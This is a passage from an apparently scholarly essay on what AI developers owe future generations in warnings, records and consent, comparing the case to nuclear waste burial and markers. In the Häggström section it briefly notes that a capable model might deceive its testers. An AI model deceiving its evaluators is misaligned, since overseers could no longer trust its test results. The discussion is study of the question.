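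The expected person therefore has to be something like "whoever is born in 2045". Floris accepts this and, following Rahul Kumar, holds that we can owe someone respect because of the kind of being she will be, even if there is no fact yet about which individual she is. Unruh (2016), in *Present Rights for Future Generations*, similarly treats right-holders as placeholders for individuals whose existence or identity may be unknown. We often have duties like this. For example, a demolition crew has to check a building for people sleeping inside, even though it does not know whether anyone is there.

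But if the building turns out to be empty, it is hard to say whom the crew wronged by not checking. The same difficulty arises if a developer concealed a danger in 2026, when there was a 95 percent chance that people would be born in 2045, and the catastrophe then killed everyone in 2040. On Floris's account, the developer wronged expected persons in 2026, but none of them ever came to exist. If the developer's act was still a wrong, it has no identifiable victim and looks much like the breach of an undirected duty. If it was a wrong only on the condition that somebody later exists, it depends on later events, which was Floris's objection to future rights.

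Defenders of future rights answer that if a catastrophe in 2040 prevents all later births, nobody is born in 2045 to acquire a right that the developer could have violated. Children born before 2040 do have rights, and the catastrophe violates them.

Tying status to probability also has the odd result that a developer can weaken later people's rights against it by making extinction more likely. If status requires a minimum probability of existing, a reckless enough developer could push later people below that minimum and owe them nothing. One could instead use the probability that they would exist if the developer behaved as it should, but how it should behave depends partly on what it owes them.

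### From interests to information

None of these philosophers derives a right for future people to be informed about risks, but Raz supplies a method for deriving rights. One starts with an interest, shows that it is important enough to justify a duty, explains why the duty falls on a particular party, and checks that no conflicting consideration defeats the duty. Performing the duty must also make a significant difference to the interest.

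Raz uses similar reasoning to argue that governments have a moral duty to publish their plans before they decide and their reasons afterwards, except on matters such as defence secrets. He thinks the right to take part in politics requires this in modern states, with their enormous bureaucracies. He notes that English law imposed no such duty at the time.

The most obvious basis for a duty to warn the woman born in 2045 is her interest in avoiding harm. This duty would require the developer to tell people who can prevent the injury what the model gets wrong, under what conditions, and what to do about it. The developer would have to warn them as soon as it had good evidence of the fault, and keep the warning available for as long as the danger lasted. The woman need not read the warning herself. At five, she could have a right that somebody warn the grid's operators, just as she has a right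 to an education she never asked for.

However, she needs a working hospital, and information is only a means to it. If the developer repairs every copy of the model, it has met this need and can do so without disclosing the flaw. Truccone-Borgogno argues that people can lose a right through no choice or fault of their own, as when a drought leaves one usable waterhole and its owners must start sharing it. He thinks a similar change can prevent a future right from arising. If every grid stops using the model by 2044, the woman may never acquire a right to a warning about it. Her interest in avoiding harm also gives the developer little reason to keep the names of those who approved the release, since a grid operator can manage without them.

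A person born in 2045 will have an interest in governing herself with knowledge of her situation, and this interest supports wider disclosure. When she turns eighteen in 2063, she may have to vote on how far AI should run hospitals or courts. To decide sensibly, she will need to know how earlier systems behaved and how well their developers judged the risks. A developer would therefore have to disclose its evaluation results, incidents that nearly caused harm, and the reasons for its decisions. It could keep some of this sealed for years, as long as it released the material before she and her contemporaries had to decide, but it would have to start keeping the record in 2026.

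Raz's argument is hard to apply to AI companies because it concerns governments, and a company does not govern future voters. Anyone extending it must show that releasing a model is enough like a public decision. This is plausible for a model that will run an electricity grid, but less so for one that writes advertisements. It is also hard to limit what must be disclosed, because almost anything about the past might help a voter. Requiring disclosure only of information that would make a significant difference would exclude most of a company's transcripts, but somebody would have to predict decades ahead which ones will matter.

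A third possible ground is her interest in knowing who, if anyone, is to blame if the blackout injures her. She may also need the answer to seek compensation. Human rights law has its own right to know, which developed around victims of grave abuses. On this ground, the developer would have to disclose who knew about the fault, when they knew, who objected, and why the release went ahead. It would owe her this only after the injury, but it would have to keep the evidence from the start, because it cannot tell in 2026 whom the model will injure.

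This argument risks being circular. If the developer owes her the file because it wronged her, she may have to prove the wrong before she can see the evidence for it. It would be better to base her claim on the injury, just as a patient can ask for her medical notes without first proving that the surgeon made a mistake. Even then, the company may have closed and the engineers may have died. She would learn the truth but receive no compensation, and it is uncertain whether her wish to know is strong enough to justify decades of record-keeping. The engineers' interests also matter. If they expect to be named, they may stop writing down their doubts, and she would learn less.

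### The near miss that nobody reports

The two accounts disagree about the near miss, where the company fixes the fault in secret and the woman born in 2045 grows up unharmed. Campos considers a parallel case, in which people ignore a ban on depleting a resource but the resource does not run out. He finds it strange to say that they harmed anyone who lives later, although what they did still seems disrespectful.

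If the company ran the model carelessly, Floris can say that it wronged expected persons in 2026, even though nothing happened to them. On the future-rights account, the company violates a future person's rights only if it frustrates one of her interests, and here she stayed safe. The company was therefore reckless, but it did not wrong her by running the model. Floris's verdict fits the thought that a drunk driver is still to blame if he gets home without hitting anyone. But one can blame the driver without thinking that he wronged any particular pedestrian.

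The company's silence is a separate matter. The fault no longer threatens her and there is no injury to explain, so her complaint about the silence has to rest on her interest in governing herself. If that interest supports a right to know, the future-rights account also implies that the company wrongs her, but only when she votes in 2063 without knowing about the near miss. If a former employee publishes the story in 2060, that wrong never occurs. On Floris's account, the company wrongs expected persons as soon as it resolves to hide the story for good, even if the employee later reveals it. A delay alone need not wrong them, since the company could still tell the story in time.

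Floris's account explains when the wrong would occur, but whether the company owed anyone the story still depends on the argument from self-government. If that argument is sound, the company could still have good reason to delay publication, because the details might help someone attack a system that living people rely on. It would have much less reason to destroy its only copy. Keeping a secure copy would be a small burden on living people, so even a weaker right could require it.

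## The view that the duty concerns future people but is owed to the living or to no one

Suppose that in 2036 the developer of the faulty 2026 model wants to destroy the only copy of the model's test file because the model is out of date, the file is embarrassing, and a lawyer has advised that old documents only cause trouble. People who hold the third view think the developer should keep the file for the sake of people born later, but does not owe this to them. They need not settle what rights the woman born in 2045 has nine years before her birth, or whether she is already an expected person. But they must give another reason for keeping the file and identify someone else who can insist on it.

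### Keeping later voters competent

In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) describes *presentism*, the tendency of democracies to favor people alive now over people who come later. Voters prefer benefits soon, politicians want results before they leave office, and many of the people a law will affect cannot vote on it yet. His remedy is *democratic trusteeship*, in which the living act as trustees of the democratic process and try to ensure that later citizens keep "competent control" over their collective decisions.

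These trustees look after the democratic process, not the whole welfare of later citizens. We do not know whether people in 2150 will want national parks, but they will need some way of deciding such things together. The principle is that whoever is old enough to vote in 2063 should find a working democracy. Because it mentions no particular individuals, it also avoids the non-identity problem. This advantage may be smaller than it looks, since according to *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), most philosophers probably believe the problem can be overcome anyway.

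Thompson's principle does not depend on a duty owed to future generations, although he also says that representatives should act in ways they can justify to those generations, which sounds like such a duty. A lighthouse keeper can keep the lamp lit for ships that nobody has built yet while owing the work only to his employer.

Thompson's definition of competence suggests a reason to preserve company files, though he does not discuss them. A majority has competent control only if it can form a sufficiently settled and "adequately informed" judgment. Voters in 2063 will need evidence of how earlier systems failed, and destroying files like this one would leave them less competent. The developer can reply that they will have newer systems to study. That reply is fair for a routine test that anybody could repeat, but nobody can reconstruct a near miss or the reasons for a release once the documents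 are gone and the engineers have forgotten.

How much the developer must do depends on which version of the principle one accepts, and Thompson leaves the choice open. Under the less demanding version, which adapts John Locke's rule that someone who takes land should leave "enough and as good" for others, later citizens should have at least as much capacity for collective decisions as we have. Under the more demanding version, we should give them as much control as we can without reducing our own.

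Even the first version, the modest one, supports keeping the file, though it may not support publishing it. Today's public sees little of what developers know, but citizens can still pass a law that opens the file, or have their representatives ask for it, as Byrne's committee asked for METR's full report. Voters in 2063 could not get the file either way if the company destroyed it in 2036. Destroying it would therefore leave them with less than today's public has, even if both were equally ignorant of its contents.

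### The planetary trust

In *The Planetary Trust*, the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss (1984) applies the idea of a trust to the planet. Each generation must preserve the diversity of the Earth's resources and pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it. Each generation is also a beneficiary of the trust, so it may use those resources.

Brown Weiss holds that future generations have rights as a class. But in *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* (1997), she accepts that one could follow the legal theorists John Austin and Hans Kelsen and speak only of obligations. Austin recognized what he called absolute duties, which can concern the members of a society, or humankind in general, without giving anyone a corresponding right. On this view, the planetary trust does not require people who are not yet born to have rights.

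A trust over forests and oceans does not obviously require anyone to keep test files, since one generation could hand on a healthy forest without notes on how it had managed it. But in her theory, as *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations* (Barresi 1997) summarizes it, each generation must also repair the damage left by earlier generations that failed in their duty. This second duty supports disclosure because people cannot repair a fault they don't know about. If the engineers of 2050 inherit an electricity grid that contains a descendant of the 2026 model, they need the model's test file to repair any faults it passed on. An outgoing trustee should therefore hand over the records along with the property.

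In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024), Brown Weiss calls for the trust to cover AI explicitly, along with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. She wants companies as well as states to assess how their actions affect future generations, and proposes a collection of "lessons learned" that everyone can consult. AI developers' near misses would be obvious entries.

Still, she includes AI because it could affect the human environment and the health of the planet. A model that marks school essays unfairly for thirty years could do a lot of harm without affecting either, so the trust gives its developer no clear reason to keep the file.

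### Duties to the living, the dead and a community

Barresi thinks that Brown Weiss's scheme rests on a contract between generations, and he doubts that such a contract is possible. Future people would be promising only to accept a benefit, which is not enough to make a contract, and people who are not yet born cannot enter into contracts anyway. He instead proposes a contract among the living, in which each person promises the others to use the Earth sustainably, because nobody can protect her own descendants unless others cooperate. Future people are *third-party beneficiaries*, meaning that the contract is for their good although they are not parties to it.

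One could extend this argument to AI records. A single company that keeps honest files may only embarrass itself, but everyone's grandchildren would be safer if all companies did. But the argument is only as strong as people's wish to make such an agreement. Barresi himself expects people to care most about those they see as closely related to them, and much less about the descendants of foreigners.

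The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duty that does not depend on agreement and is meant to explain what future people's rights cannot. For example, nobody has a right to be brought into existence, so those rights give us no reason to ensure that there are any future people at all. The suggested duty is to respect the valuable things that earlier people left us and the valuable projects of living people that extend into the future. We should not willfully destroy those things or the social practices the projects depend on. We owe this duty to present and past people, although future people benefit from it.

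This view helps explain whom a developer wrongs if a catastrophe kills everyone in 2040 and no one is born later who could complain. The developer has still ruined the projects of everyone who planted an orchard or founded a school for later generations. If a warning could have prevented the catastrophe, the developer owed that warning to the living, and perhaps also to the dead.

The same duty gives weaker support for keeping an old test file. The engineer who wrote the report in 2026 may have hoped that later engineers would learn from it, and deleting it frustrates that hope even if she died in 2031. But deleting one file does not destroy the practice of learning from failures, although it might if the whole industry deleted such files. The duty also gives no clear reason to publish a file or to write down the reasons for a decision.

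De-Shalit (1998), in *Future generations, obligations to*, suggests that the most plausible approach may be communitarianism, which holds that obligations can rest on a sense of community that extends into the future. A nation or a profession outlasts its members, and someone who belongs to one may have duties simply as a member. One could argue that disclosure is such a duty, because a community cannot learn from its mistakes if some members hide the evidence. This seems right for engineers, who share an interest in old failures, but it works less well for everyone else affected by a widely used model. A developer in San Francisco may share no community with a hospital patient in Lagos, now or in 2050, even though the patient may need the warning more than anyone.

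### Whether a company can be a trustee

Thompson writes for citizens and their representatives, and the public trust doctrine in law also makes the government the trustee. *Nature's Trust Paradigm for a Sustaining Economy* applies that doctrine to climate change. On this account, the government must protect crucial natural resources for present and future citizens, and no legislature can give the trust away. An AI company doesn't fit the role of trustee well, because nobody appointed it and its investors expect a profit, while a trustee may not normally profit at the beneficiaries' expense.

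Brown Weiss's trust covers more parties, including companies, since they belong to a generation. But when everyone shares a duty, it is hard to say what any one party must do. The developer differs from everyone else because it has the only copy of the file. It has not agreed to be a trustee, but neither has someone who finds a stranger's passport, and he still shouldn't burn it. This supports a modest duty to keep the file, or at least to offer it to an archive before deleting it. It does not make the developer responsible for how well voters in 2063 understand AI.

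The larger responsibility fits states better, and states can impose part of it on companies. Thompson speculatively suggests *posterity impact statements*, in which a government would have to justify any adverse effects of its actions on the democratic capacities of future citizens, and which it would defend before an independent authority. If a government had to write such a statement before letting AI run an electricity grid, it would need the developer's test results, and would have to make the developer produce and keep them.

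The company would then have an ordinary legal duty to the state. That duty would be easier to enforce than a trust, but a later government could repeal it, and it might not apply to a developer based in another country.

### Who may object to the deletion

All these positions give the developer some reason to keep the file, but they differ on who could complain if it did not and who could release it from the duty.

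| Basis of the duty | Who may complain of being wronged | Who may release the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to people born later | Those people, once they exist | Only those people, who cannot do so yet |
| Agreement among the living | Any party to the agreement | The parties together |
| Owed to present and past people | Living people whose projects suffer | The living for themselves, but nobody for the dead |
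| Trust | The beneficiaries, who may include the living | Not the trustees |
| Owed to no one | Nobody, though anyone may criticize | Nobody |

Only the person to whom a duty is owed can waive it, so no one can waive an undirected duty, which is owed to no one. If everyone alive in 2036 consented, that would end an agreement among them, but it would not end an undirected duty to preserve the evidence.

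The living can decide that something else matters more. Suppose the file also explains how to disable hospital equipment, and the developer cannot separate that part from the rest. If the duty is undirected, the living can weigh the evidence against the danger, and if they weigh it correctly, they owe nobody anything for it afterwards. If the duty is directed, deleting the file might still be right, but the developer would probably owe the woman born in 2045 something in its place, such as an account of what it destroyed and why.

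Trustees have less freedom. They may exchange one asset for another if this serves the trust, for example by replacing a dangerous file with a safe summary, but they may not trade an asset for a benefit to themselves. A legislature that let companies delete their files in return for investment and jobs would be selling something it held for others.

The agreement among the living protects later people least. In American law, the parties to a contract can usually change it until the beneficiary accepts or relies on it, and people who are not yet born can do neither.

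Enforcement is a separate matter, because the law can let someone sue on another's behalf. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed forty-two children to sue for themselves and for future generations to stop large-scale leasing of the country's original rain forest. Brown Weiss thinks the court was protecting the rights of future generations as a class, but she reports that Barresi uses the same case to support his theory of individual rights. The children could go to court on either reading. For somebody trying to stop the deletion in 2036, finding a judge willing to hear her would likewise matter more than having the correct theory of rights. But if nobody sued in time, the theory would matter again, because the woman born in 2045 would have a complaint of her own only if the duty was owed to her.

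### What international texts require

International texts also differ on whether future people have rights. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau collected millions of signatures for a Bill of Rights for Future Generations. Brown Weiss says that Cousteau's work led in significant part to UNESCO's 1997 declaration, but the declaration's title refers to the *responsibilities* of present generations, not the rights of future ones. The term "present generations" includes AI companies but does not single them out.

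The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), drafted by a group that Sandy Liebenberg chaired, count it as a violation if a state develops or uses AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of future generations' rights. They also require states to protect those rights against companies and to give representatives of future generations a right to seek and receive relevant information. They require companies to investigate how their products might affect human rights, and to prevent, "disclose" and remedy adverse effects.

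A developer that followed these principles would struggle to justify the deletion, although the principle on companies sets no period for keeping evidence. Maastricht University describes the principles as an expert opinion, and they are not a treaty. Someone who doubts that future people have rights could still adopt the same rules about information.

World leaders were more cautious in the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which promises to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* contrasts this kind of wording with the recognition of future generations as holders of rights. The United Nations' earlier *Co-facilitators' Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (March 2024) would have guaranteed future generations' rights to the highest standard of health, and called for wide sharing of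 knowledge and data and for transparent access to information. The final text mentions a right to health without saying that future generations hold it. It also promises "inclusive and equitable access to knowledge, science and information", but that commitment no longer includes the word "transparent".

The declaration gives governments the primary role and treats the private sector as a partner for cooperation, so it places no duty on companies. A government could cite it to support a law on AI records, but a developer that deleted its records would not breach it. The UN General Assembly plans to review progress during its eighty-third session, which begins in 2028.

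### Offices that speak for future people

A developer that no longer wanted its file could hand it to someone who acts for later generations. In early 2024 Brown Weiss listed several national bodies that do this, including a Commissioner for Future Generations in Wales, an ombudsperson in Hungary and a parliamentary committee in Finland. The 2015 act that created the Welsh commissioner places duties on public bodies in Wales, so the commissioner could press a Welsh health board to find out how a model had performed in tests, but could not order a developer in California to hand over its files.

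Thompson takes his model from the Tribune of the Plebs in the Roman Republic, an office outside ordinary politics that could intervene for a class with no other representation. His modern version would be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. Experts would understand a test file more easily, but citizens would be more like the people they spoke for. Citizens can also learn a good deal, and he reports that nearly all members of a British Columbia assembly, chosen more or less at random, became remarkably competent in the technical side of electoral systems.

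His trustees could temporarily stop a government action that seriously threatened later democratic control, while an independent court reviewed their challenge. A similar power over companies would suit the case of the file, because a few months' delay would do the developer little harm, whereas nobody can reverse a deletion. But a body that accepted such files would need secure storage and staff who could tell which details were still dangerous.

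Such an office would also have to last. By early 2024 Israel no longer had its ombudsperson, and France's council for future generations had existed only briefly. If a developer deposited a file sealed until 2063, the office might close before anyone could read it. The law creating the office would need to specify who takes over the files if it closes, perhaps a national archive.

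## The view that future people are owed protection or consent, not a warning

Suppose the developer of the faulty 2026 model publishes its test results, warns every grid operator, and deposits the file in a national archive, but releases the model anyway. Nobody acts on the warnings, and in 2050 the girl born in 2045 is in the hospital that loses power. People who hold the fourth view think the company still wronged her, because it owed her protection from the danger or a say in whether to run the risk, and its warnings gave her neither. Similarly, Parfit's landowner would still be at fault if he had put a notice beside his man-trap, especially if the child who walked into it was five.

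### Shrader-Frechette on buried waste

The fullest version of this argument concerns nuclear waste. In *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette (1993) opposed the American plan to bury spent reactor fuel permanently under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The waste would stay dangerous for more than ten thousand years, but regulations required the steel canisters to resist corrosion for as little as three hundred. Government experts agreed that the repository would leak, and she distrusted predictions that it would leak slowly. At Maxey Flats, a Kentucky site for less dangerous waste, plutonium travelled two miles in less than ten years, although officials had said it would take 24,000 years to move half an inch.

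Her first objection is about equality. People alive now get most of the benefit of nuclear electricity, while later people bear most of the risk from the waste. She holds that everyone has the same basic claim to bodily security, so treating one generation worse than another has to be justified. Supporters of burial can reply that later generations benefit too, because nuclear power leaves them more fossil fuel and a cooler climate. She answers that the risks themselves would still be unfairly distributed. But if someone in 2500 gained more from the cooler climate than they lost from the waste, it is hard to see what their complaint would be, unless we could easily have given them the cooler climate without the waste.

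Shrader-Frechette thinks it would have been better to keep nuclear waste for about a century in monitored stores from which people could retrieve it, while research continued. In *Mortgaging the Future* (2005) she also attacked a proposal to set one limit on radiation exposure for the next 10,000 years and another for everyone later, which she saw as the end of equal protection. The Ecologist's *Should future generations be forced to deal with our nuclear legacy?* (2011) reports that the philosopher Behnam Taebi also believes we have a duty not to harm later generations, but would allow a much higher limit after 10,000 years.

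Her second objection is about due process. People injured by someone else's recklessness can normally sue for damages, but nobody can collect from ancestors who died centuries ago. She proposes a trust fund, which would help, but nobody can know whether it would be large enough. When she wrote, American law limited liability for a nuclear accident to just over $7 billion, while the government put the cost of the Chernobyl accident at $358 billion. A person injured in 2050 by an AI model whose developer closed in 2035 would be in a similar position.

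### Consent by proxy

Shrader-Frechette's third objection is that future people have not consented. She borrows the standard from medicine, where informed consent requires disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and competence. A surgeon has to tell the patient the risks, help her understand them and not pressure her, and the patient has to be capable of deciding. People who do not exist yet can't understand the risks or decide whether to accept them, so the question is whether the living can consent for them, as parents do for a baby.

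She gives several reasons to doubt it. The two or three generations that benefit from nuclear power are probably a small minority of everyone the waste could affect. Even they do not agree to burial, since 80 percent of Nevadans opposed the repository, and people who would face a greater risk are unlikely to be more willing. She also cites John Rawls's argument that we should put up with unjust majority decisions only if the burdens even out over time, which they do not here because they always fall on later generations.

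Nevadans may be better proxies for future people than other Americans are, even if they are an unrepresentative group to ask. Like future people, they would bear the risk while most of the benefit went to others.

The proxies' consent was also defective. Officials could not disclose effects they did not know about, and no one can properly understand a risk that is mostly uncertain. The proxies were also under pressure, because a state could receive millions of dollars a year for hosting the repository only if it gave up its right to veto it, and the nuclear industry was planning a $9 million advertising campaign to change Nevadans' minds. Predicting that later people will approve does not make up for the lack of valid consent, just as a surgeon who operates without permission cannot rely on the patient being grateful afterwards.

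Shrader-Frechette does not seem to reject proxy consent altogether. In *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity* (2000), she argues that people often see a conflict between the welfare of the living and that of later generations where there is none, partly because they ignore the conditions for proxy consent. She also complains that people in these discussions try to maximize welfare and neglect rights. Her earlier book suggests that a good proxy would need to know the risk, be free from pressure and bear a fair share of the burden.

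Consenting to AI risks on behalf of future people requires disclosure. People in 2026 cannot decide for a woman born in 2045 unless they know what the developer's tests found and how uncertain the results are. They need this information before the release, so a file sealed until 2063, when she turns 18, would come too late. Someone who thinks that developers owe future people consent instead of a warning should therefore still want a good deal of disclosure, though mainly to the living.

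### What a warning allows people to refuse

The historian of science Peter Galison gives warnings a larger role. His *Nuclear Consent in Space and Time* (2012) begins with communities near a proposed waste site, which he thinks should be able to refuse it. In Sweden, the nuclear waste company first proposed eight sites, and the communities at all eight refused. It then approached two towns that already had nuclear facilities, with an agreement that the town it passed over would get the larger share of the benefits. The company chose Östhammar, which was to receive 25 percent, while Oskarshamn was to receive 75 percent.

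People living thousands of years from now cannot take part in such a negotiation. But Galison thinks they can still give a kind of consent if they know where the waste is and can avoid touching it by accident. A driller who understands a marker and drills anyway has accepted the risk. This assumes that someone can make a lasting marker that the driller can understand.

Galison's idea works only for dangers that people can avoid. A warning marker lets a driller avoid the site, but it doesn't help a farmer whose groundwater is already contaminated, unless she can get water from somewhere else. Shrader-Frechette worries mostly about leaks and Galison about accidental digging, so they disagree less than they seem to. Similarly, a hospital manager who reads about a fault in an AI model can buy a different system, but a five-year-old patient can't, and neither can her parents if they have never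 heard of the model.

The obvious reply to Shrader-Frechette is that, even with protections, every hospital, bridge and power station leaves some risk to people who never agreed to it, and a warning is the best we can do about that risk. She accepts that consent is never perfect, but says that going ahead without it becomes harder to justify as the risk and the uncertainty grow.

The reply is more convincing if there is a limit on how much risk can remain. *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (Doorn, 2025) discusses a proposal to close off the North Sea with two enormous dams. They would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas, but would turn the sea into a freshwater lake that later generations would have to live with. Doorn argues that we should preserve later people's options, and that some projects may need a ceiling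 on the risks they impose on future generations. If we accept a ceiling, a developer could use warnings to deal with risks below it, but not to excuse risks above it.

Protecting future people may depend on informing them, as it would for the engineers who have to repair the grid in 2050. The monitored stores that Shrader-Frechette prefers would be dangerous if the staff of 2080 did not know what was in the canisters.

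### A warning in place of a safer design

American courts face a similar question when a manufacturer sells a dangerous product with a warning label. They often consult the *Restatements*, which are influential but non-binding summaries of the law. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article in *South Carolina Lawyer* (2021), describes a conflict between two of them. Under a comment in the older one, an adequate warning could make up for a design flaw. Under the newer one, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a risk with a safer design must do so, and may not leave a significant part of the risk to a warning. If no safer design is feasible, adequate warnings are normally enough.

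FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a case that shows the difference between warning people and protecting them. A man saw a prominent warning against fitting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of an exploding tire throwing someone into the air. He fitted it anyway, and the explosion left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design. The Texas Supreme Court held the manufacturer liable despite the warning.

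Under the newer standard, a developer that could have repaired its model at reasonable cost could not send grid operators a notice instead. But if nobody knew how to repair the model, the standard might well allow the developer to sell it with a warning. Shrader-Frechette's reasoning is stricter and suggests that the developer should wait until it knows more.

The law is lenient partly because customers can choose. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, notes that respecting autonomy includes respecting people's right to buy dangerous products, and that some customers want a cheaper product even if it is less safe. Someone who buys a cheap ladder saves money and takes the risk himself. The child in hospital in 2050 made no such choice and may not have saved any money. The same is true of living bystanders, but they can at least campaign against the product before it goes on sale. So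 if we use product law as a guide to what developers owe people not yet born, we should probably apply a stricter standard.

### Risking everyone without asking

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applies the idea of consent to AI. He imagines that you are in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman had not asked the people he might endanger. Far more lives were at stake, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that such a model would cause a catastrophe.

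OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and the catastrophe did not happen. His objection still applies, because a passenger could object to the jump even after the taxi had landed safely.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. Attaching an honest warning to each release would not change that probability.

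Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He does not think that everyone must consent individually, because if each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead. Developers would also have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their present tests can show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable model might deceive its testers. If he is right, developers should disclose the weaknesses of their tests along with the results.

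Häggström sets future generations aside as an "impractical detour" when AI might kill people who are alive today by 2030. But if the danger is that close, today's voters would share it with future people, which makes them more trustworthy proxies than voters who would escape it. Voters who approved a waste repository in 1993 had little at stake, because they would be dead long before the canisters failed. If an AI catastrophe came in 2040, most of the voters of 2026 would die in it alongside the children born in between. They are still imperfect proxies, since a dying man who hopes that AI will cure him may accept a risk that no child would want. And if the danger is a grid failure in 2050 or later, many of the voters who approved the model will have enjoyed its benefits and died before it happens.

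### Dangers that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair it or switch it off. If the developer publishes the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot get the copies back. If it does this in 2026, and the woman born in 2045 reads in 2063 that the model can help people attack hospital computers, it is not obvious what she could do about it.

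She could avoid using the model, but that would not stop anybody else. Buried waste stays roughly where it is, so people can be warned away from it, but copies of a model may be anywhere. A warning would still be useful if there were a defence. Hospitals could fix the weaknesses that the model exploits or keep older equipment in reserve, but they would need to know long before 2063.

If there is no defence, or the harm has already happened, the information cannot protect a future person. Suppose someone used the model to create a disease that is now permanent. Learning where it came from might help her assign blame or support better laws, but she cannot decline to live in a world that has the disease. For harms like this, a warning is useful only if it reaches people before the developer publishes the weights.

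This gives the developer a reason to wait, because it can still publish the weights later if they prove safe but cannot withdraw published weights that prove dangerous. Doorn's advice to preserve later people's options also supports waiting, though she is writing about physical projects such as dams. But outsiders can find faults in published weights that the developer missed, and future people could lose that benefit if every developer kept its models secret. Giving independent researchers supervised access might provide some of that benefit without making the release permanent.

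### Protection by forgetting

If we owe future people protection rather than a warning, it may sometimes be better to tell them nothing. On November 6, 1991, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then France's industry minister, told the Senate that any burial of nuclear waste should be irreversible, so that "no one would remember exactly where the sites are". He worried that a terrorist might dig up the waste five hundred, one thousand or two thousand years later.

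The sociologist Yannick Barthe explains the reasoning in a chapter of Aparicio's *Making nuclear waste governable* (2010). Engineers trusted deep rock more than human institutions. A surface store would need guards for thousands of years, whereas a sealed repository would need none. The remaining danger was that someone would dig into it. Planners could prevent accidents by choosing granite or clay, which later people would have little reason to mine. They could also seal the site and let everyone forget it to prevent theft, since a marker would only help thieves. According to The Ecologist, Finland's engineers similarly intended to remove every trace of their Onkalo repository from the surface.

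The argument is better than it sounds. If protection is all that matters, and a marker would attract more thieves than it would deter innocent drillers, we should not put one up. But nobody knows how many of either there will be.

Galison quotes Strauss-Kahn but insists that both reversible and irreversible burial need warnings, because people may break in by accident. Choosing rock of little interest reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since people drilling for underground heat, for example, might be interested in granite. Shrader-Frechette concedes that burial makes theft less likely, but replies that it merely exchanges that risk for a higher risk of leaks. A leak would be worse if the site were forgotten, because people who fell ill would not know where to look for the cause.

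French critics objected that later generations might learn how to destroy the waste or find a use for it, and that irreversible burial would take this choice away from them. Barthe observes that this put the project's scientists in an awkward position. They were asking the public to trust science to predict how rock would behave over a hundred thousand years, but they defended irreversible burial on the grounds that nobody could be sure research would produce anything better.

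The critics largely won. In 1998 the French government announced that its policy would be based on reversibility, and Reflets de la physique (2018) lists a 2016 law that set out how to create a reversible deep repository. But Barthe points out that the waste becomes harder to retrieve over time, even as better ways of treating it become more likely to exist. Once the site is sealed, people will again have to decide whether to preserve the memory of it.

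Strauss-Kahn's reasoning depends on the danger being harmless until someone seeks it out. A pathogen recipe that a developer discovers during a test is such a danger, and destroying it might protect people better than any warning. But the fault in the 2026 model can black out a hospital whether or not anybody remembers it, and deleting the test file would only make the fault harder to find.

Strauss-Kahn also argued publicly for forgetting, before senators who could disagree with him, and the official record of the debate still contains his words. If a company decides privately what later people should forget, nobody else can tell whether it is protecting them or itself.

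## Whether a warning can last and be understood: nuclear waste repositories

A developer can hardly owe people in 2050 or 2150 a warning if no message could reach them or make sense to them. Planners of nuclear waste repositories have the longest experience with this problem. They have worked on it since 1981, at first for readers thousands of years away and later also for readers only a few generations away.

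### What lasts, and how much it can carry

In 1981 the US Department of Energy convened the Human Interference Task Force to find out whether there were reasonable ways to make future generations less likely to break into buried nuclear waste by accident. In its 1984 report, *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities*, the task force was fairly optimistic that the right steps could make such accidents much less likely, perhaps for thousands of years. The main step was to tell people that the repository existed, so the task force spent most of its two years studying communication. It considered permanent markers and widely distributed records, and worked on a universal symbol for dangerous buried waste. If the thousands of American sites that hold non-radioactive hazardous waste all used the symbol too, people might still recognize it after their language had changed.

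The task force also wanted to know what had survived from the past. EPA's *Passive Institutional Controls*, a chapter by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a study that Maureen Kaplan did for it of six ancient sites, including Stonehenge, the Egyptian pyramids and the Great Wall of China. Monuments of stone or earth that needed no maintenance had survived best. Metal was a poor choice, because people tend to reuse it. Kaplan also divided messages into four levels:

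1. Something is here.
2. Something is here, and it is dangerous.
3. Basic information, such as what is here, who put it here and why, what not to do, and where to learn more.
4. The full record, including plans, drawings and environmental studies.

Detailed warnings are harder to pass on to readers in the distant future than simple ones. An earth mound can last for thousands of years, but it can convey only the first level and perhaps the second. The third and fourth levels need writing, and full records are usually kept on paper, plastic or electronic media, which are much less likely to survive than a mound.

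In 1985 the EPA issued a rule, 40 CFR 191.14(c), that requires disposal sites to have "the most permanent markers, records, and other passive institutional controls practicable" to show where the waste is and why it is dangerous. Passive institutional controls also include public archives, government ownership of the land, and any other way of preserving knowledge about the site. The EPA meant them as an extra precaution, because predictions covering 10,000 years are uncertain. A separate part of the rule limits how much radioactive material may escape.

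### Two designs for one site

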